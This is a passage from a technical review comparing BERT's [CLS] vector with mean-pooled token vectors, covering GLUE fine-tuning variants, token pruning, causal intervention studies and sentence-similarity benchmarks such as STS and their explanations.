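| CoLA | 8,500 | 53.59 | 55.32 | 55.88 | 55.35 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 92.55 | 92.62 | 92.32 | 92.74 |
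| QNLI | 105,000 | 90.96 | 91.15 | 90.49 | 90.73 |
| QQP | 364,000 | 90.65 | 90.59 | 90.67 | 90.65 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | 84.27 | 84.22 | 84.37 | 83.82 |
| Average | | 79.63 | 80.02 | 80.70 | 80.88 |

The full version gains 1.25 points on average, almost all of it on WNLI, RTE, MRPC and CoLA. Behrendt and colleagues write that it beats plain [CLS] on seven of the nine tasks, but their scores show losses on QNLI, MNLI and STS-B. On QQP, accuracy is the same and F1 is slightly higher.

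Even the gains on small tasks are uncertain. More than a third of the total improvement comes from WNLI, where plain [CLS] does no better than guessing between two answers and its score varies between seeds by about as much as the gain. Without WNLI, the average gain falls to 0.85 points.

A test of how many layers to include gives another estimate of the noise. With only one layer, taking the maximum over layers changes nothing, so the full version should be identical to the one with extra attention alone. Yet the full version with one layer scored 63.18 on RTE in that test, while the version with extra attention alone scored 64.98 in the main results. Plain [CLS] scored 63.42. A difference of two points on RTE may therefore be noise. Behrendt and colleagues also chose the number of layers using the same validation sets on which they report their results.

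MRPC is the most convincing case, with a gain of 3.5 points. The overall pattern is also plausible, since a few thousand examples may be too few to teach BERT to gather all the relevant information in the first position. With 100,000 or more examples, giving the classifier more tokens and layers makes no consistent difference, which suggests that the final [CLS] vector already contains what it needs.

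### Several [CLS] tokens

In *Multi-CLS BERT*, Chang, Sun and colleagues (2022) gave the encoder five [CLS] tokens instead of one. They expected the tokens to capture different aspects of a text, such as its topic and sentiment.

At first, the five vectors quickly became almost identical during pretraining. Giving each its own output layer didn't solve the problem, because the vectors below those layers still converged. Chang and colleagues therefore inserted a separate linear layer for each [CLS] token after layers 4 and 8. For fine-tuning, they combined the five final vectors h₁ to h₅ into one:

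c = Σₖ (Wₖ − W̄) hₖ

Here Wₖ is a learned matrix for token k, and W̄ is the average of the five matrices. If the matrices were all equal, c would be zero for every text and the classifier could not work, so training has to keep them different.

They continued pretraining the released BERT-base, using a version of the four-task combination that Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz found worked best. The table gives GLUE scores averaged over 16 runs, with four fine-tuning seeds for each of four pretraining seeds.

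| Model | 100 examples per task | 1,000 examples per task | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released BERT | 55.71 | 71.67 | 82.05 |
| Four pretraining tasks, ordinary [CLS] | 59.29 | 73.26 | 83.30 |
| Multi-CLS method with one [CLS] | 57.84 | 73.28 | 83.40 |
| Multi-CLS method with five [CLS] | 61.80 | 74.10 | 83.47 |

With 100 examples per task, a model with five [CLS] tokens scored 4 points higher than the same set-up with one, and 2.5 points higher than the best single-[CLS] model. With all the training data, the advantage was 0.07 points, about the size of the standard error. These averages come from many more runs than those in *MaxPoolBERT* and show the same trend.

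The extra tokens probably don't add much information about the text. Chang and colleagues compare them to an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged so that some errors cancel out. In a smaller comparison with 1,000 examples per task, the model with five tokens scored 74.49 and the model with one scored 73.30. Combining five fine-tuned copies of each model raised the scores to 75.35 and 75.20, which removed most of the difference. With 100 examples, ensembling reduced the gap only from 4.9 to 3.3 points, so the extra tokens may also help in some other way.

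All five tokens could attend to the whole text, and the pretraining tasks trained them to summarise it, but without special measures their summaries were nearly identical. Ten tokens also performed worse than five.

### Removing tokens layer by layer

Goyal and colleagues designed PoWER-BERT mainly to make BERT faster. It discards some token vectors in every layer, so later layers have fewer to process. It never discards [CLS], which the classifier still uses to make its prediction.

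To decide which vectors to keep, the method adds up the attention that each token receives. If A_h[v, w] is the weight that token v puts on token w in head h, the score of w is

s(w) = Σ_h Σ_v A_h[v, w]

In a three-token input with a single head, a word that receives weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 would score 1.0. The layer keeps the highest-scoring vectors and drops the rest. Different texts therefore lose different words, but each layer keeps the same number of vectors for every text in a task. The method learns these numbers in an extra round of training that penalizes each vector kept, and then trains the shortened model again.

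RTE inputs have 256 positions, including padding. The model kept 153 vectors after the first layer, 80 after the sixth and 5 after the last. Over the 12 layers, it processed 868 vectors instead of 3,072. Its accuracy was 67.4%, against 68.1% for ordinary BERT. On all 11 test sets, the score dropped by at most one point and the model ran 2 to 4.5 times as fast. Goyal and colleagues had set the penalty to keep the drop within 1%, so the finding is how many vectors they could remove within that limit.

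The scoring rule does better than chance, although Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that heavily attended tokens often contribute little is a reason to doubt it. With the same number of vectors kept per layer, the rule reached 88.3% on SST-2, compared with 85.7% for random positions and 85.4% for the first positions. When Goyal and colleagues removed single vectors from a model without retraining it, removing a high-scoring vector changed more predictions than removing a low-scoring one, and removals in later layers generally had less effect.

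### Collected by [CLS] or shared by all tokens

The later layers may need so few vectors because [CLS] has already collected the content or because the remaining tokens all carry it. Goyal and colleagues favour the second explanation, which they call diffusion of information. On SST-2, the average cosine similarity between a text's token vectors rises from layer to layer. They argue that attention mixes the tokens until any of them can support the prediction.

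The shortened model's accuracy shows only that the content reaches [CLS] by some route before the other vectors are removed, and retraining could have made the model move it sooner. The test in which other positions replaced [CLS] with a loss of 1.2 points is better evidence for sharing, but it covers only the last layer. In the early layers, the choice of tokens mattered, so the content can't have been equally available at every position.

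Token vectors can also differ in content despite having a high cosine similarity. Brunner and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MRPC and CoLA, then used cosine distance to try to match each token's vector with its own vector from the layer below. Fine-tuning made this only slightly harder in the last layers, so the tokens had not become interchangeable. Most likely, every token vector in the last layer carries the evidence for the label and also keeps information about its own word. If so, a classifier could get a simple property such as sentiment from [CLS] or from many other tokens.

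### Swapping vectors between texts

A [CLS] classifier reads only the final [CLS] vector, but the model may compute the answer at other positions and move it to [CLS] in a late layer. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) tested where a fine-tuned BERT uses particular information. They ran the model on two inputs, copied the hidden vector at one position and layer from the second run into the first, and then ran the remaining layers. If the model uses a property stored in that vector, the prediction should change as if the first input had the second input's value for that property.

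Geiger and colleagues used artificial sentence pairs such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The task had the same three answers as MNLI, and the model got 88.5% right. A logical procedure can solve these pairs in steps, such as first working out how the two object phrases relate, so it also gives the correct answer when an intermediate result is swapped for one from another example. They compared the model with this procedure on a million ordered pairs of examples, swapping the model's vectors at the relevant words, [CLS] and [SEP].

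For the relation between the object phrases, the best match was in layer 4, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence's object. The same relation could be decoded with probes at nearly every position tested, but the swaps showed that the model used it at only a few. For relations between single content words, such as two nouns, probes were almost perfect everywhere except at [CLS] and [SEP]. The model seems to do at least some of the intermediate steps at the positions of the words themselves.

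An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020), is consistent with this. It tested swaps at [CLS] and two compared words in each of BERT's 12 layers, 36 places in all. The most promising place was at one of the two words, in layer 3. But the swaps in both studies target an intermediate step of the reasoning, so they don't measure how much the model depends on [CLS] overall.

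A *Lab Note* of January 2026 measured that with a simpler design. It used image transformers, which also have a [CLS] token, and shuffled the [CLS] vectors among 128 images at one layer to see how the accuracy of the final predictions changed. Probes could recover information about the correct label from [CLS] well before the last layers, but shuffling the vectors at those earlier layers barely reduced accuracy.

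No one appears to have published the same test for BERT. Shuffling before the first layer would change nothing, because [CLS] starts with the same vector for every text, and shuffling after the last layer would reduce accuracy to chance. We don't know at which layer accuracy would start to fall.

### Blocking attention and deleting the token

In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) provide an indirect answer for search. They studied three BERT-type models that take a query and a document as one input and compute a relevance score from [CLS]. For each model, they trained masks to suppress as much attention as possible without changing the scores. On ten test collections, the masks lowered ranking quality by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no difference was statistically significant.

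In the attention that survived, the query and the document first exchange information. Much of the result then gathers in the query's tokens and moves to [CLS] only in the last few layers. In MiniLM, the smallest model, this transfer takes about three of the 12 layers. The two larger models, which started from BERT-base and BERT-large, take more. The information [CLS] takes in earlier therefore seems to matter little for the score, at least in MiniLM. The evidence is weaker for the largest model, whose attention was hard to reduce without hurting its rankings.

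A model may need the [CLS] token even if it doesn't need the token's early content. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) masks tokens in image transformers so that no position can attend to them, but it exempts [CLS] because masking that token made accuracy collapse. This need not conflict with the *Lab Note*, where shuffling was harmless. Shuffling leaves a normal [CLS] vector in place, while masking removes a token on which the heads may have learned to place unused attention.

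It is unknown whether BERT depends on [CLS] in this way. The tests on SST-2 and on typical adjectives show that a fine-tuned classifier doesn't need the final [CLS] vector, but the token was still in the input, where the other positions could attend to it. A stricter test would be to delete [CLS], fine-tune the encoder with a classifier on the mean of the remaining tokens, and compare the result with a mean-based classifier that keeps [CLS] in the input. No such experiment seems to have been published.

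## The sentence-similarity test on pretrained BERT

A similarity score compares two vectors as they are, unlike a trained classifier. On this kind of test, the [CLS] vector of a pretrained BERT does far worse than the mean of the token vectors. The best-known evidence is in *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019), which mainly presents a version of BERT trained for similarity but also scores the ordinary pretrained model as a baseline.

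### Protocol and scores

Encoding sentences separately saves a lot of computation. To find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, a BERT model that takes two sentences as one input has to process 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs. Reimers and Gurevych put this at about 65 hours on one GPU. Encoding all 10,000 sentences separately takes about 5 seconds, and comparing the stored vectors takes a fraction of a second. But the comparison is only useful if sentences with similar meanings have vectors that are close together.

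Semantic textual similarity (STS) benchmarks test whether they do. Each benchmark consists of sentence pairs with human ratings from 0 to 5. "A plane is taking off" and "An air plane is taking off", for example, have a rating of 5. Reimers and Gurevych used seven datasets: the STS tasks from the SemEval workshops of 2012 to 2016, the STS benchmark (STSb) and SICK-R. They encoded each sentence alone, computed the cosine similarity of each pair, and compared the results with the ratings by Spearman's rank correlation. For n pairs without ties, this is

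ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between pair i's rank by cosine and its rank by human rating. Suppose four pairs have ratings of 5, 4, 2 and 0 and cosines of 0.98, 0.99, 0.96 and 0.95. The first two pairs are in the wrong order, so Σ dᵢ² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, which researchers report as 80. Only the order matters, so it does no harm that the unrelated pair has a cosine of 0.95.

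The table gives the scores for both BERT vectors and for the average of GloVe vectors. GloVe is an older method that gives each word one vector regardless of context.

| Dataset | GloVe mean | BERT mean | BERT [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS 2012 | 55.14 | 38.78 | 20.16 |
| STS 2013 | 70.66 | 57.98 | 30.01 |
| STS 2014 | 59.73 | 57.98 | 20.09 |
| STS 2015 | 68.25 | 63.15 | 36.88 |
| STS 2016 | 63.66 | 61.06 | 38.08 |
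| STSb | 58.02 | 46.35 | 16.50 |
| SICK-R | 53.76 | 58.40 | 42.63 |
| Average | 61.32 | 54.81 | 29.19 |

The average of BERT's token vectors scores 16 to 38 points higher than [CLS] on every dataset. It still scores below GloVe on every dataset except SICK-R, so it is not a good sentence embedding either.

These scores are for the [CLS] vector, not the pooler output. According to SBERT's *STS Models* documentation page, the two BERT scores on STSb came from bert-as-service, which returns hidden states. If Reimers and Gurevych kept the tool's default setting, their scores come from layer 11 rather than the last layer.

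The test also differs from pretraining in ways that affect both vectors. The input is a single sentence, and *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) points out that it contains no masked tokens.

### The same vectors with a classifier

Reimers and Gurevych also tested the vectors on seven practical classification tasks from SentEval, the toolkit that supplied the probing tasks described earlier. For each task, SentEval trains a logistic regression on the frozen vectors and measures its accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation. It trains on nine tenths of the data, tests on the rest, and repeats this until every example has been in a test set.

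| Task | GloVe mean | BERT mean | BERT [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews) | 77.25 | 78.66 | 78.68 |
| CR (product reviews) | 78.30 | 86.25 | 84.85 |
| SUBJ (subjective or objective) | 91.17 | 94.37 | 94.21 |
| MPQA (opinion phrases) | 87.85 | 88.66 | 88.23 |
| SST (film reviews) | 80.18 | 84.40 | 84.13 |
| TREC (question types) | 83.0 | 92.8 | 91.4 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 72.87 | 69.45 | 71.13 |
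| Average | 81.52 | 84.94 | 84.66 |

The gap between [CLS] and the mean shrinks from almost 26 points to 0.3, and both now beat GloVe. [CLS] is level with the mean on MR and 1.7 points ahead on MRPC. MRPC is the closest of these tasks to STS because it is the only one that compares two sentences, but it is weak evidence in favour of [CLS]. About two thirds of its pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "paraphrase" would score almost as well as either BERT vector.

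Reimers and Gurevych explain the contrast by how each test uses the vectors. Cosine similarity treats all 768 numbers equally, while logistic regression can give some of them more weight than others. A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an encoder gives "the cat sat" the vector (10, 1, 0) and "bond prices fell" the vector (10, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is

(10·10 + 1·0 + 0·1) / (√101 · √101) = 100/101 ≈ 0.99

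As in the earlier example with past and present tense, a large shared number keeps the cosine similarity high even though the vectors differ. A linear classifier can still tell them apart by subtracting the third number from the second, which gives 1 for the cat and −1 for the bonds. Without the first number, the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine similarity is 0.

A large component that is the same in every sentence's vector would not by itself lower an STS score. If every vector began with 10 and the remaining parts were equally long, removing the 10 would not change how cosine ranks the pairs. Real encoders can give high cosines to unrelated sentences and still rank pairs sensibly. *L3Cube-MahaSBERT and HindSBERT* (Joshi, Kajale and colleagues, 2022) reports that a Marathi BERT gave a cosine of 0.973 to a news sentence about train maintenance and one about a murder, and 0.998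 to two nearly identical sentences about cricket.

The similarity ranking can be wrong when a large number in the vectors varies for reasons mostly unrelated to meaning. Suppose "a cat was sitting" has the vector (2, 1, 0), perhaps because the first number depends on sentence length. Its cosine similarity to "the cat sat" is 21/√505, or about 0.93, which is lower than the 0.99 between "the cat sat" and the sentence about bonds. The classifier still classifies all three sentences correctly.

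Euclidean distance gives the same wrong ranking, since the two cat sentences are 8 apart while a cat sentence and the bond sentence are only 1.4 apart. Reimers and Gurevych likewise found that results stayed roughly the same when they replaced cosine similarity with Euclidean or Manhattan distance.

The STS result therefore shows that distances between pretrained [CLS] vectors match human similarity judgements poorly, not that the vectors lack the information. But the SentEval result does not prove that they contain all of it, because the two tests also measure different things. Most SentEval tasks concern one property, such as whether a review is positive, while an STS rating depends on everything the two sentences say. A cleaner comparison would train a small regression model on the frozen [CLS] vectors to predict the STS ratings.

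Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019) give a reason for caution in *Universal Text Representation from BERT*. They tested hidden states from bert-as-service on a wider set of SentEval tasks, scored each result relative to the best model on that task, and averaged the scores over BERT's layers.

| Type of task | [CLS] | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic similarity | 34.1 | 84.5 |
| Text classification | 90.7 | 95.4 |
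| Entailment | 72.4 | 89.3 |
| Surface information | 45.6 | 78.9 |
| Syntactic information | 78.2 | 86.0 |
| Semantic information | 90.3 | 93.7 |

The gap between [CLS] and the mean is again largest for similarity and small for text classification. But [CLS] does much worse on entailment and on surface information, such as sentence length, even with a classifier trained on the vectors. Part of this may come from averaging over layers, since in the lowest layers [CLS] contains little information about the text. Still, the near tie that Reimers and Gurevych found probably depends on their choice of tasks, and it doesn't show that a classifier can get everything from [CLS] that it can get from the mean.

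### Other encoders and languages

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *WhiteningBERT*, repeated the STS comparison with four encoders. They specify the vectors as the last-layer hidden state at the first position and the mean of all last-layer vectors, including [CLS]. BERT averaged 33.47 with [CLS] and 55.96 with the mean over the same seven datasets, close to the original result.

Other groups agree on the score for BERT's mean but not always on the score for [CLS]. On STSb, Huang and colleagues got 20.29 with [CLS] and 47.29 with the mean. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) reports the same two scores to one decimal place, which suggests that both groups used the same vectors. *Evaluation of BERT and ALBERT Sentence Embedding Performance on Downstream NLP Tasks* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) also reports 47.29 with the mean, but only 6.43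 with [CLS].

Since the means match exactly, the difference must come from how Choi and colleagues obtained the [CLS] embedding. They do not say whether they used the [CLS] vector or the pooler output. They describe it as the vector that predicts sentence-level context during pretraining, which is strictly the pooler output. Using the pooler output would explain the low score, but it is a guess that they did. Their ALBERT score of 0.86 for [CLS] has the same uncertainty.

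The next table gives scores for other encoders on STSb or a machine translation of it. The English scores come from Huang and colleagues, except for ALBERT's, which come from Choi and colleagues. The Marathi and Hindi scores come from Joshi, Kajale and colleagues, who don't say how they extracted the [CLS] embedding.

| Encoder | Language | [CLS] | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | English | 0.9 | 47.8 |
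| DistilBERT (a six-layer relative of BERT) | English | 31.0 | 57.2 |
| RoBERTa | English | 38.8 | 55.4 |
| LaBSE | English | 67.2 | 71.0 |
| Multilingual BERT | Marathi | 16 | 48 |
| MahaBERT | Marathi | 27 | 55 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Marathi | 30 | 39 |
| MahaRoBERTa | Marathi | 29 | 55 |
| LaBSE | Marathi | 70 | 72 |
| Multilingual BERT | Hindi | 16 | 48 |
| HindBERT | Hindi | 25 | 52 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Hindi | 34 | 46 |
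| HindRoBERTa | Hindi | 22 | 53 |
| LaBSE | Hindi | 70 | 72 |

The mean scores highest in every row, but by very different margins. The gap nearly disappears for LaBSE, a multilingual encoder. Unlike the others, LaBSE was already trained on similarity, because its pretraining pulls the vectors of translated sentences together.

RoBERTa's first token does much better than BERT's, even though RoBERTa was pretrained without a sentence-level task. It averages 49.10 over the seven datasets, against 57.57 for the mean of the token vectors. Omitting next-sentence prediction evidently doesn't make the first token's distances worse than BERT's, though the models also differ in training data and training time.

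MahaRoBERTa and HindRoBERTa are versions of a multilingual RoBERTa trained further on Marathi and Hindi text, respectively. They score 16 and 7 points higher than XLM-RoBERTa when the sentence embedding is the mean of the token vectors, but 1 and 12 points lower when it is the first token's vector.

Isbister and Sahlgren (2020), in *Why Not Simply Translate?*, tested two Swedish BERT models on a machine translation of STSb. They mention in a footnote, without giving figures, that [CLS] consistently scored lower than the mean. The Swedish, Marathi and Hindi replications all use translations of the same English sentence pairs, so any peculiarity of STSb is likely to affect all of them.

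On other datasets, [CLS] occasionally scores higher than the mean. On SICK-R, LaBSE scores 69.43 with [CLS] and 68.36 with the mean. Vasileiou and Eberle found a larger reversal for ordinary BERT on BIOSSES, a set of biomedical sentence pairs rated by five experts, where [CLS] scored 63.7 and the mean 54.6. BIOSSES has just 100 pairs, and a correlation of about 0.6 on so few pairs has a standard error of 6 or 7 points, so the reversal could be chance. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the mean will do better on specialised texts.

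### Broad topics and clusters

Joshi, Kajale and colleagues also used their vectors to classify texts by the k-nearest-neighbour method, which gives a text the most common label among the k training texts with the closest vectors. The method learns no weights for the individual numbers in a vector, so it depends on plain distance, as the STS test does.

With MahaBERT, accuracy on news articles about sports, entertainment and lifestyle was 99% with [CLS] and 98% with the mean. On headlines it was 90% and 91%, and on tweet sentiment it was 74% and 78%. The gap was sometimes wider, such as 72% against 83% for multilingual BERT on the headlines, but it was usually much smaller than on STS.

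Distances between [CLS] vectors therefore do reflect broad topics, so the equal weighting of all numbers can't fully explain the poor STS scores. The nearest-neighbour method succeeds if a few of the closest texts out of thousands share the right topic, whereas a good STS score requires the distances to rank all pairs correctly, including pairs that differ only in a detail.

Clustering is a harder test of the same distances because it uses no labels. In *Unsupervised Document and Template Clustering using Multimodal Embeddings*, Sampaio and Maxcici (2025) compared [CLS] with the mean in the last hidden layer of LayoutLMv1, a relative of BERT that also takes in each word's position on the page. They used 1,200 scanned or synthetic pages, 200 from each of six classes: invoices, receipts, death certificates and three kinds of identity document.

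They grouped the pages with k-means, which assigns each page to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its pages, and repeats until the groups stop changing. They set k to the true number of classes. They scored the result with the adjusted Rand index, which checks whether each pair of pages is together or apart in both the groups and the true classes. The index is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random groups.

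The index was 0.709 with the mean and 0.551 with [CLS]. With DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and doesn't require the number of classes in advance, it was 0.691 with the mean and 0.466 with [CLS]. DBSCAN left 7% of pages outside any cluster with the mean and 13% with [CLS].

The [CLS] clusters were nevertheless slightly more compact and better separated, with a silhouette score of 0.527 against 0.476 under k-means. The silhouette score ignores the true classes, so the [CLS] vectors could score higher even though their clusters matched the document types less well. Perhaps the clusters reflected some other property of the pages. Sampaio and Maxcici attribute the result to LayoutLMv1's pretraining, which predicts masked words and does not train the first token to separate kinds of document. They did not test this explanation, and the comparison covers one encoder and one collection of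 pages, but it extends the finding beyond STS to longer texts and a practical task.

### Shared words in STS

A method can raise its STS score by detecting words that two sentences share. In the Swedish test, TF-IDF, which only counts words and gives rare ones more weight, reached a correlation of 0.547 with the human ratings, while averaged vectors from the two Swedish BERT models reached only 0.419 and 0.484. These are Pearson correlations, which depend on the size of the scores as well as their order, so they aren't directly comparable with the Spearman scores above.

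Vasileiou and Eberle broke the similarity scores down into contributions from individual token pairs. A dot product multiplies the values at matching positions in two vectors and adds the results. At each position, their method, BiLRP, divides each sentence's value among its tokens, then multiplies the shares of every pair of tokens, one from each sentence. If the value at one position is 2 in both vectors, that position adds 4 to the dot product. If "cat" accounts for 1.5 of that 2 in each sentence, the pair cat–cat gets 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 of the 4. Adding up a pair's products over all 768 positions gives its score.

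In encoders without fine-tuning, pairs of identical tokens often had high scores. In highly similar sentences from BIOSSES, the top pairs for BERT's mean included tumor–tumor and leukemia–leukemia. On STSb, the mean's largest contribution came from the [SEP]–[SEP] pair, which is present for every pair of inputs, followed by noun–noun pairs. With [CLS], noun–noun and noun–verb pairs were among the largest contributors. In this respect [CLS] was closer than the mean to the trained Sentence-BERT model, although it had by far the lowest STSb score of the three. The kinds of words that contribute most therefore don't explain the difference in quality.

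Shared words plausibly help the mean more than [CLS], since every word's own vector is part of the mean. A dataset with less word overlap could test this, and Reimers and Gurevych used one, with 6,000 pairs of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. Two arguments count as similar only if they make the same claim for similar reasons, and they often do so in different words. The GloVe average scored only 34.00 on these pairs, and TF-IDF scored 42.95. Reimers and Gurevych did not score the pretrained BERT vectors on them, so it remains unclear how much of the mean's lead over [CLS] would remain when similar sentences share few words.

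## Why averaging beats [CLS] without fine-tuning

On the similarity benchmarks, the mean of a pretrained BERT's token vectors gets an average score of 54.81, and the [CLS] vector gets 29.19, although a classifier can often perform nearly as well with either. The gap has four main explanations: pretraining gave [CLS] no suitable target, the mean preserves information about the sentence's words, the distances between vectors are distorted and don't reflect what the vectors contain, and averaging cancels noise. Several groups have tried to raise the scores without labelled data. Each method changes only some of these factors, so the results help distinguish between the explanations.

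### No suitable training target for [CLS]

Neither of BERT's pretraining tasks compares the vectors of two separate texts. Li, Zhou and colleagues point this out in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, but argue that masked language modelling (MLM) still teaches similarity indirectly. To predict a hidden word x from its context c, the model multiplies the context's vector h by the word's vector w. In a well-trained model, the result is roughly

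h·w ≈ PMI(x, c) + log p(x) + λ

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is high when the word and the context occur together more often than chance would predict. Of the other two terms, one depends only on how common the word is and the other only on the context. If "cat" often fills the gap in both "the … purred" and "the … chased a mouse", training moves both context vectors towards the vector for "cat", and so towards each other.

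This argument doesn't extend to the final [CLS] vector, because MLM doesn't predict any words from it. Next-sentence prediction (NSP) does train that vector, but only on pairs of segments, so a single sentence is unusual input for it. If [CLS] does poorly at similarity because MLM predicts no words from it, then a single vector that MLM did train should do well, even without averaging.

*PromptBERT* (Jiang, Jiao et al., 2022) comes close to testing this. It puts each sentence into the template *This sentence: "…" means*, followed by a mask token and a full stop, and uses the final vector at the mask as the embedding. With BERT's weights unchanged, this vector averaged 67.85 over the seven STS datasets, against 52.57 for the mean of the last layer. A frozen BERT can therefore produce a good summary of a sentence at a single position if the input is set up so that the word predicted there depends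 on the sentence's meaning.

However, the template changes the input as well as the position the vector is read from. On the development set of the STS benchmark (STSb), placing the mask directly after the sentence scored 39.34. Adding "means" raised the score to 63.56, and the full template reached 73.44. Jiang and colleagues chose the wording by these scores, so the method uses some human ratings. Their main comparison also leaves out the [CLS] vector of the same templated input, which the template might also have improved.

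Results from Chinese encoders suggest that NSP may be part of the problem. Su Jianlin (苏剑林, 2021), in *Which Unsupervised Semantic Similarity Method is the Strongest?*, compared [CLS] with two averages, one over the last layer and one over the first and last layers. The table shows two of the five datasets: a Chinese translation of STSb, and PAWS-X, a paraphrase test whose sentence pairs share most of their words.

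| Encoder | STSb: [CLS] | STSb: last layer | STSb: first + last | PAWS-X: [CLS] | PAWS-X: last layer | PAWS-X: first + last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.65 | 57.48 | 61.66 | 15.15 | 16.68 | 15.12 |
| NEZHA | 35.84 | 60.35 | 61.94 | 14.90 | 18.35 | 13.98 |
| RoBERTa | 66.91 | 61.67 | 64.09 | 16.23 | 16.08 | 15.02 |
| WoBERT | 64.12 | 59.43 | 61.37 | 18.15 | 16.83 | 15.54 |
| RoFormer | 59.91 | 58.98 | 61.40 | 20.15 | 16.53 | 15.30 |

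The STSb results don't fit the idea that [CLS] does badly only because it lacks a training target. If that were the only reason, [CLS] should do worst in encoders without NSP. But its vectors beat the last-layer mean in WoBERT and RoFormer, which come without NSP weights, and trail it by more than 22 points in BERT and NEZHA, which come with them.

It is less clear whether the Chinese RoBERTa was trained with NSP. The original RoBERTa recipe drops NSP, but the Chinese model's files include a pooler, the extra layer that NSP trains. In the large version, the pooler output scores within 0.2 points of [CLS] on all five datasets. Random pooler weights would produce this result, since a random projection roughly preserves angles. But in the large BERT, the pooler output scores 10 points lower than [CLS] on STSb. The large RoBERTa therefore probably had no NSP training, and its [CLS] vector scores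 only 3 points below averaging.

NSP may thus harm distances between [CLS] vectors more than having no target would. A vector trained mainly to indicate whether two segments match may vary in ways unrelated to meaning when there is only one segment. The English results agree only partly, because [CLS] trails the mean by less in RoBERTa than in BERT but trails in both. These encoders also differ in their training text and tokenisation, and some may share starting weights, so they aren't five independent tests.

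### Word content and shared words

To predict hidden words, MLM needs token vectors that contain a lot of information about individual words. In BERT's training, some of the tokens to be predicted also appear unchanged in the input. The average of the token vectors may therefore act much like a bag of words, a representation of which words occur but not their order. Sentences with similar meanings often share words, so this alone would give a fair STS score. If this explanation is right, averaging vectors from the lowest layers, which are closest to the words themselves, should work about as well as averaging those from the top.

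In English BERT, averaged token vectors do better than [CLS]. Huang and colleagues averaged the token vectors from layer 1, from the last layer, and from both layers together, and scored each average on the seven STS datasets.

| Encoder | Layer 1 | Last layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 62.23 | 55.96 | 62.97 |
| RoBERTa | 56.00 | 57.57 | 59.53 |
| DistilBERT | 59.89 | 61.99 | 64.12 |
| LaBSE | 54.32 | 70.67 | 71.56 |

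Eleven more layers lower BERT's score by 6 points. The upper layers add only about 2 points in RoBERTa and DistilBERT, but they add 16 in LaBSE, which is pretrained by comparing translated sentences.

Jiang and colleagues went one step lower and averaged BERT's static token embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token before the first layer. These contain no context at all. They scored 56.02, and the last layer scored 52.57. (Huang and colleagues report 55.96 for that same last-layer mean. The two groups agree exactly on STSb and SICK-R but not on the yearly STS tasks, where some researchers pool all the pairs and others average over subsets. Scores from different papers can therefore differ by a few points for this reason alone.)

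Averaging can work well even when the token vectors carry no meaning. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (Stankevičius and Lukoševičius, 2024) gave every token a random vector, averaged the vectors for each sentence, and applied simple post-processing to the averages. The results almost matched embeddings from BERT on the STS tasks.

This is possible because long random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. If two sentences have n and m different words, k of them in common, and all word vectors have the same length, then the cosine similarity of their averages is about

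k / √(nm)

For two six-word sentences with three words in common, this gives 3/6 = 0.5. If the sentences have no words in common, it gives about 0, even if they mean the same thing. A method that measures only shared tokens can therefore get close to BERT on these benchmarks.

Similarity scores computed from BERT's averaged token vectors follow wording more closely than human ratings do. Li and colleagues compared both with edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one sentence into the other. On STSb, the correlation (×100) with edit distance was −50.49 for BERT's scores and −24.61 for the human ratings. Sentences one word apart can have opposite meanings, as in "I like this restaurant" and "I dislike this restaurant".

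PAWS-X tests the opposite case, because nearly all its sentence pairs share most of their words, whether or not they mean the same thing. In the Chinese BERT, the mean's lead over [CLS] shrinks from 23 points on STSb to 1.5 on PAWS-X. All PAWS-X scores are very low, which leaves little room for any difference, but that can't explain why adding the first layer to the average helps all five encoders on STSb and hurts all five on PAWS-X. The word-content explanation predicts this reversal, because the first layer is closest to the words.

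Most of the evidence for this explanation concerns the mean, and it doesn't explain why the [CLS] vectors of some Chinese encoders outscore the mean on STSb. The mean is also more than a bag of words. Averages of static vectors are identical for "dog chased human" and "human chased dog", but BERT's contextual vectors differ with word order, and probes can recover some word-order information from their mean.

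### Distorted distances

A third explanation is that the vectors contain enough information about meaning, but cosine similarity doesn't reflect it because of how the vectors are arranged. Researchers usually describe this problem as anisotropy, meaning that the vectors point in similar directions, so even unrelated sentences have high cosine similarities. A related problem is that a few of the 768 dimensions, called outlier dimensions, have values so large that they dominate every comparison.

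Li and colleagues trace anisotropy to word frequency. In BERT's embedding table, vectors have an average length of 0.95 for the 100 most common words and 1.45 for words beyond rank 5,000. Common words also lie closer together than rare words, so a vector's position depends partly on how common its word is. They also suspect that the sparse regions around rare words contain "holes" where positions mean little, and that averages of token vectors can land in them.

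Their remedy, BERT-flow, leaves BERT unchanged and trains a second network that converts each sentence embedding u into a new vector z. The training adjusts this network until the new vectors follow a standard Gaussian distribution, a round cloud that has the same spread in every direction. It maximises

log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂u|

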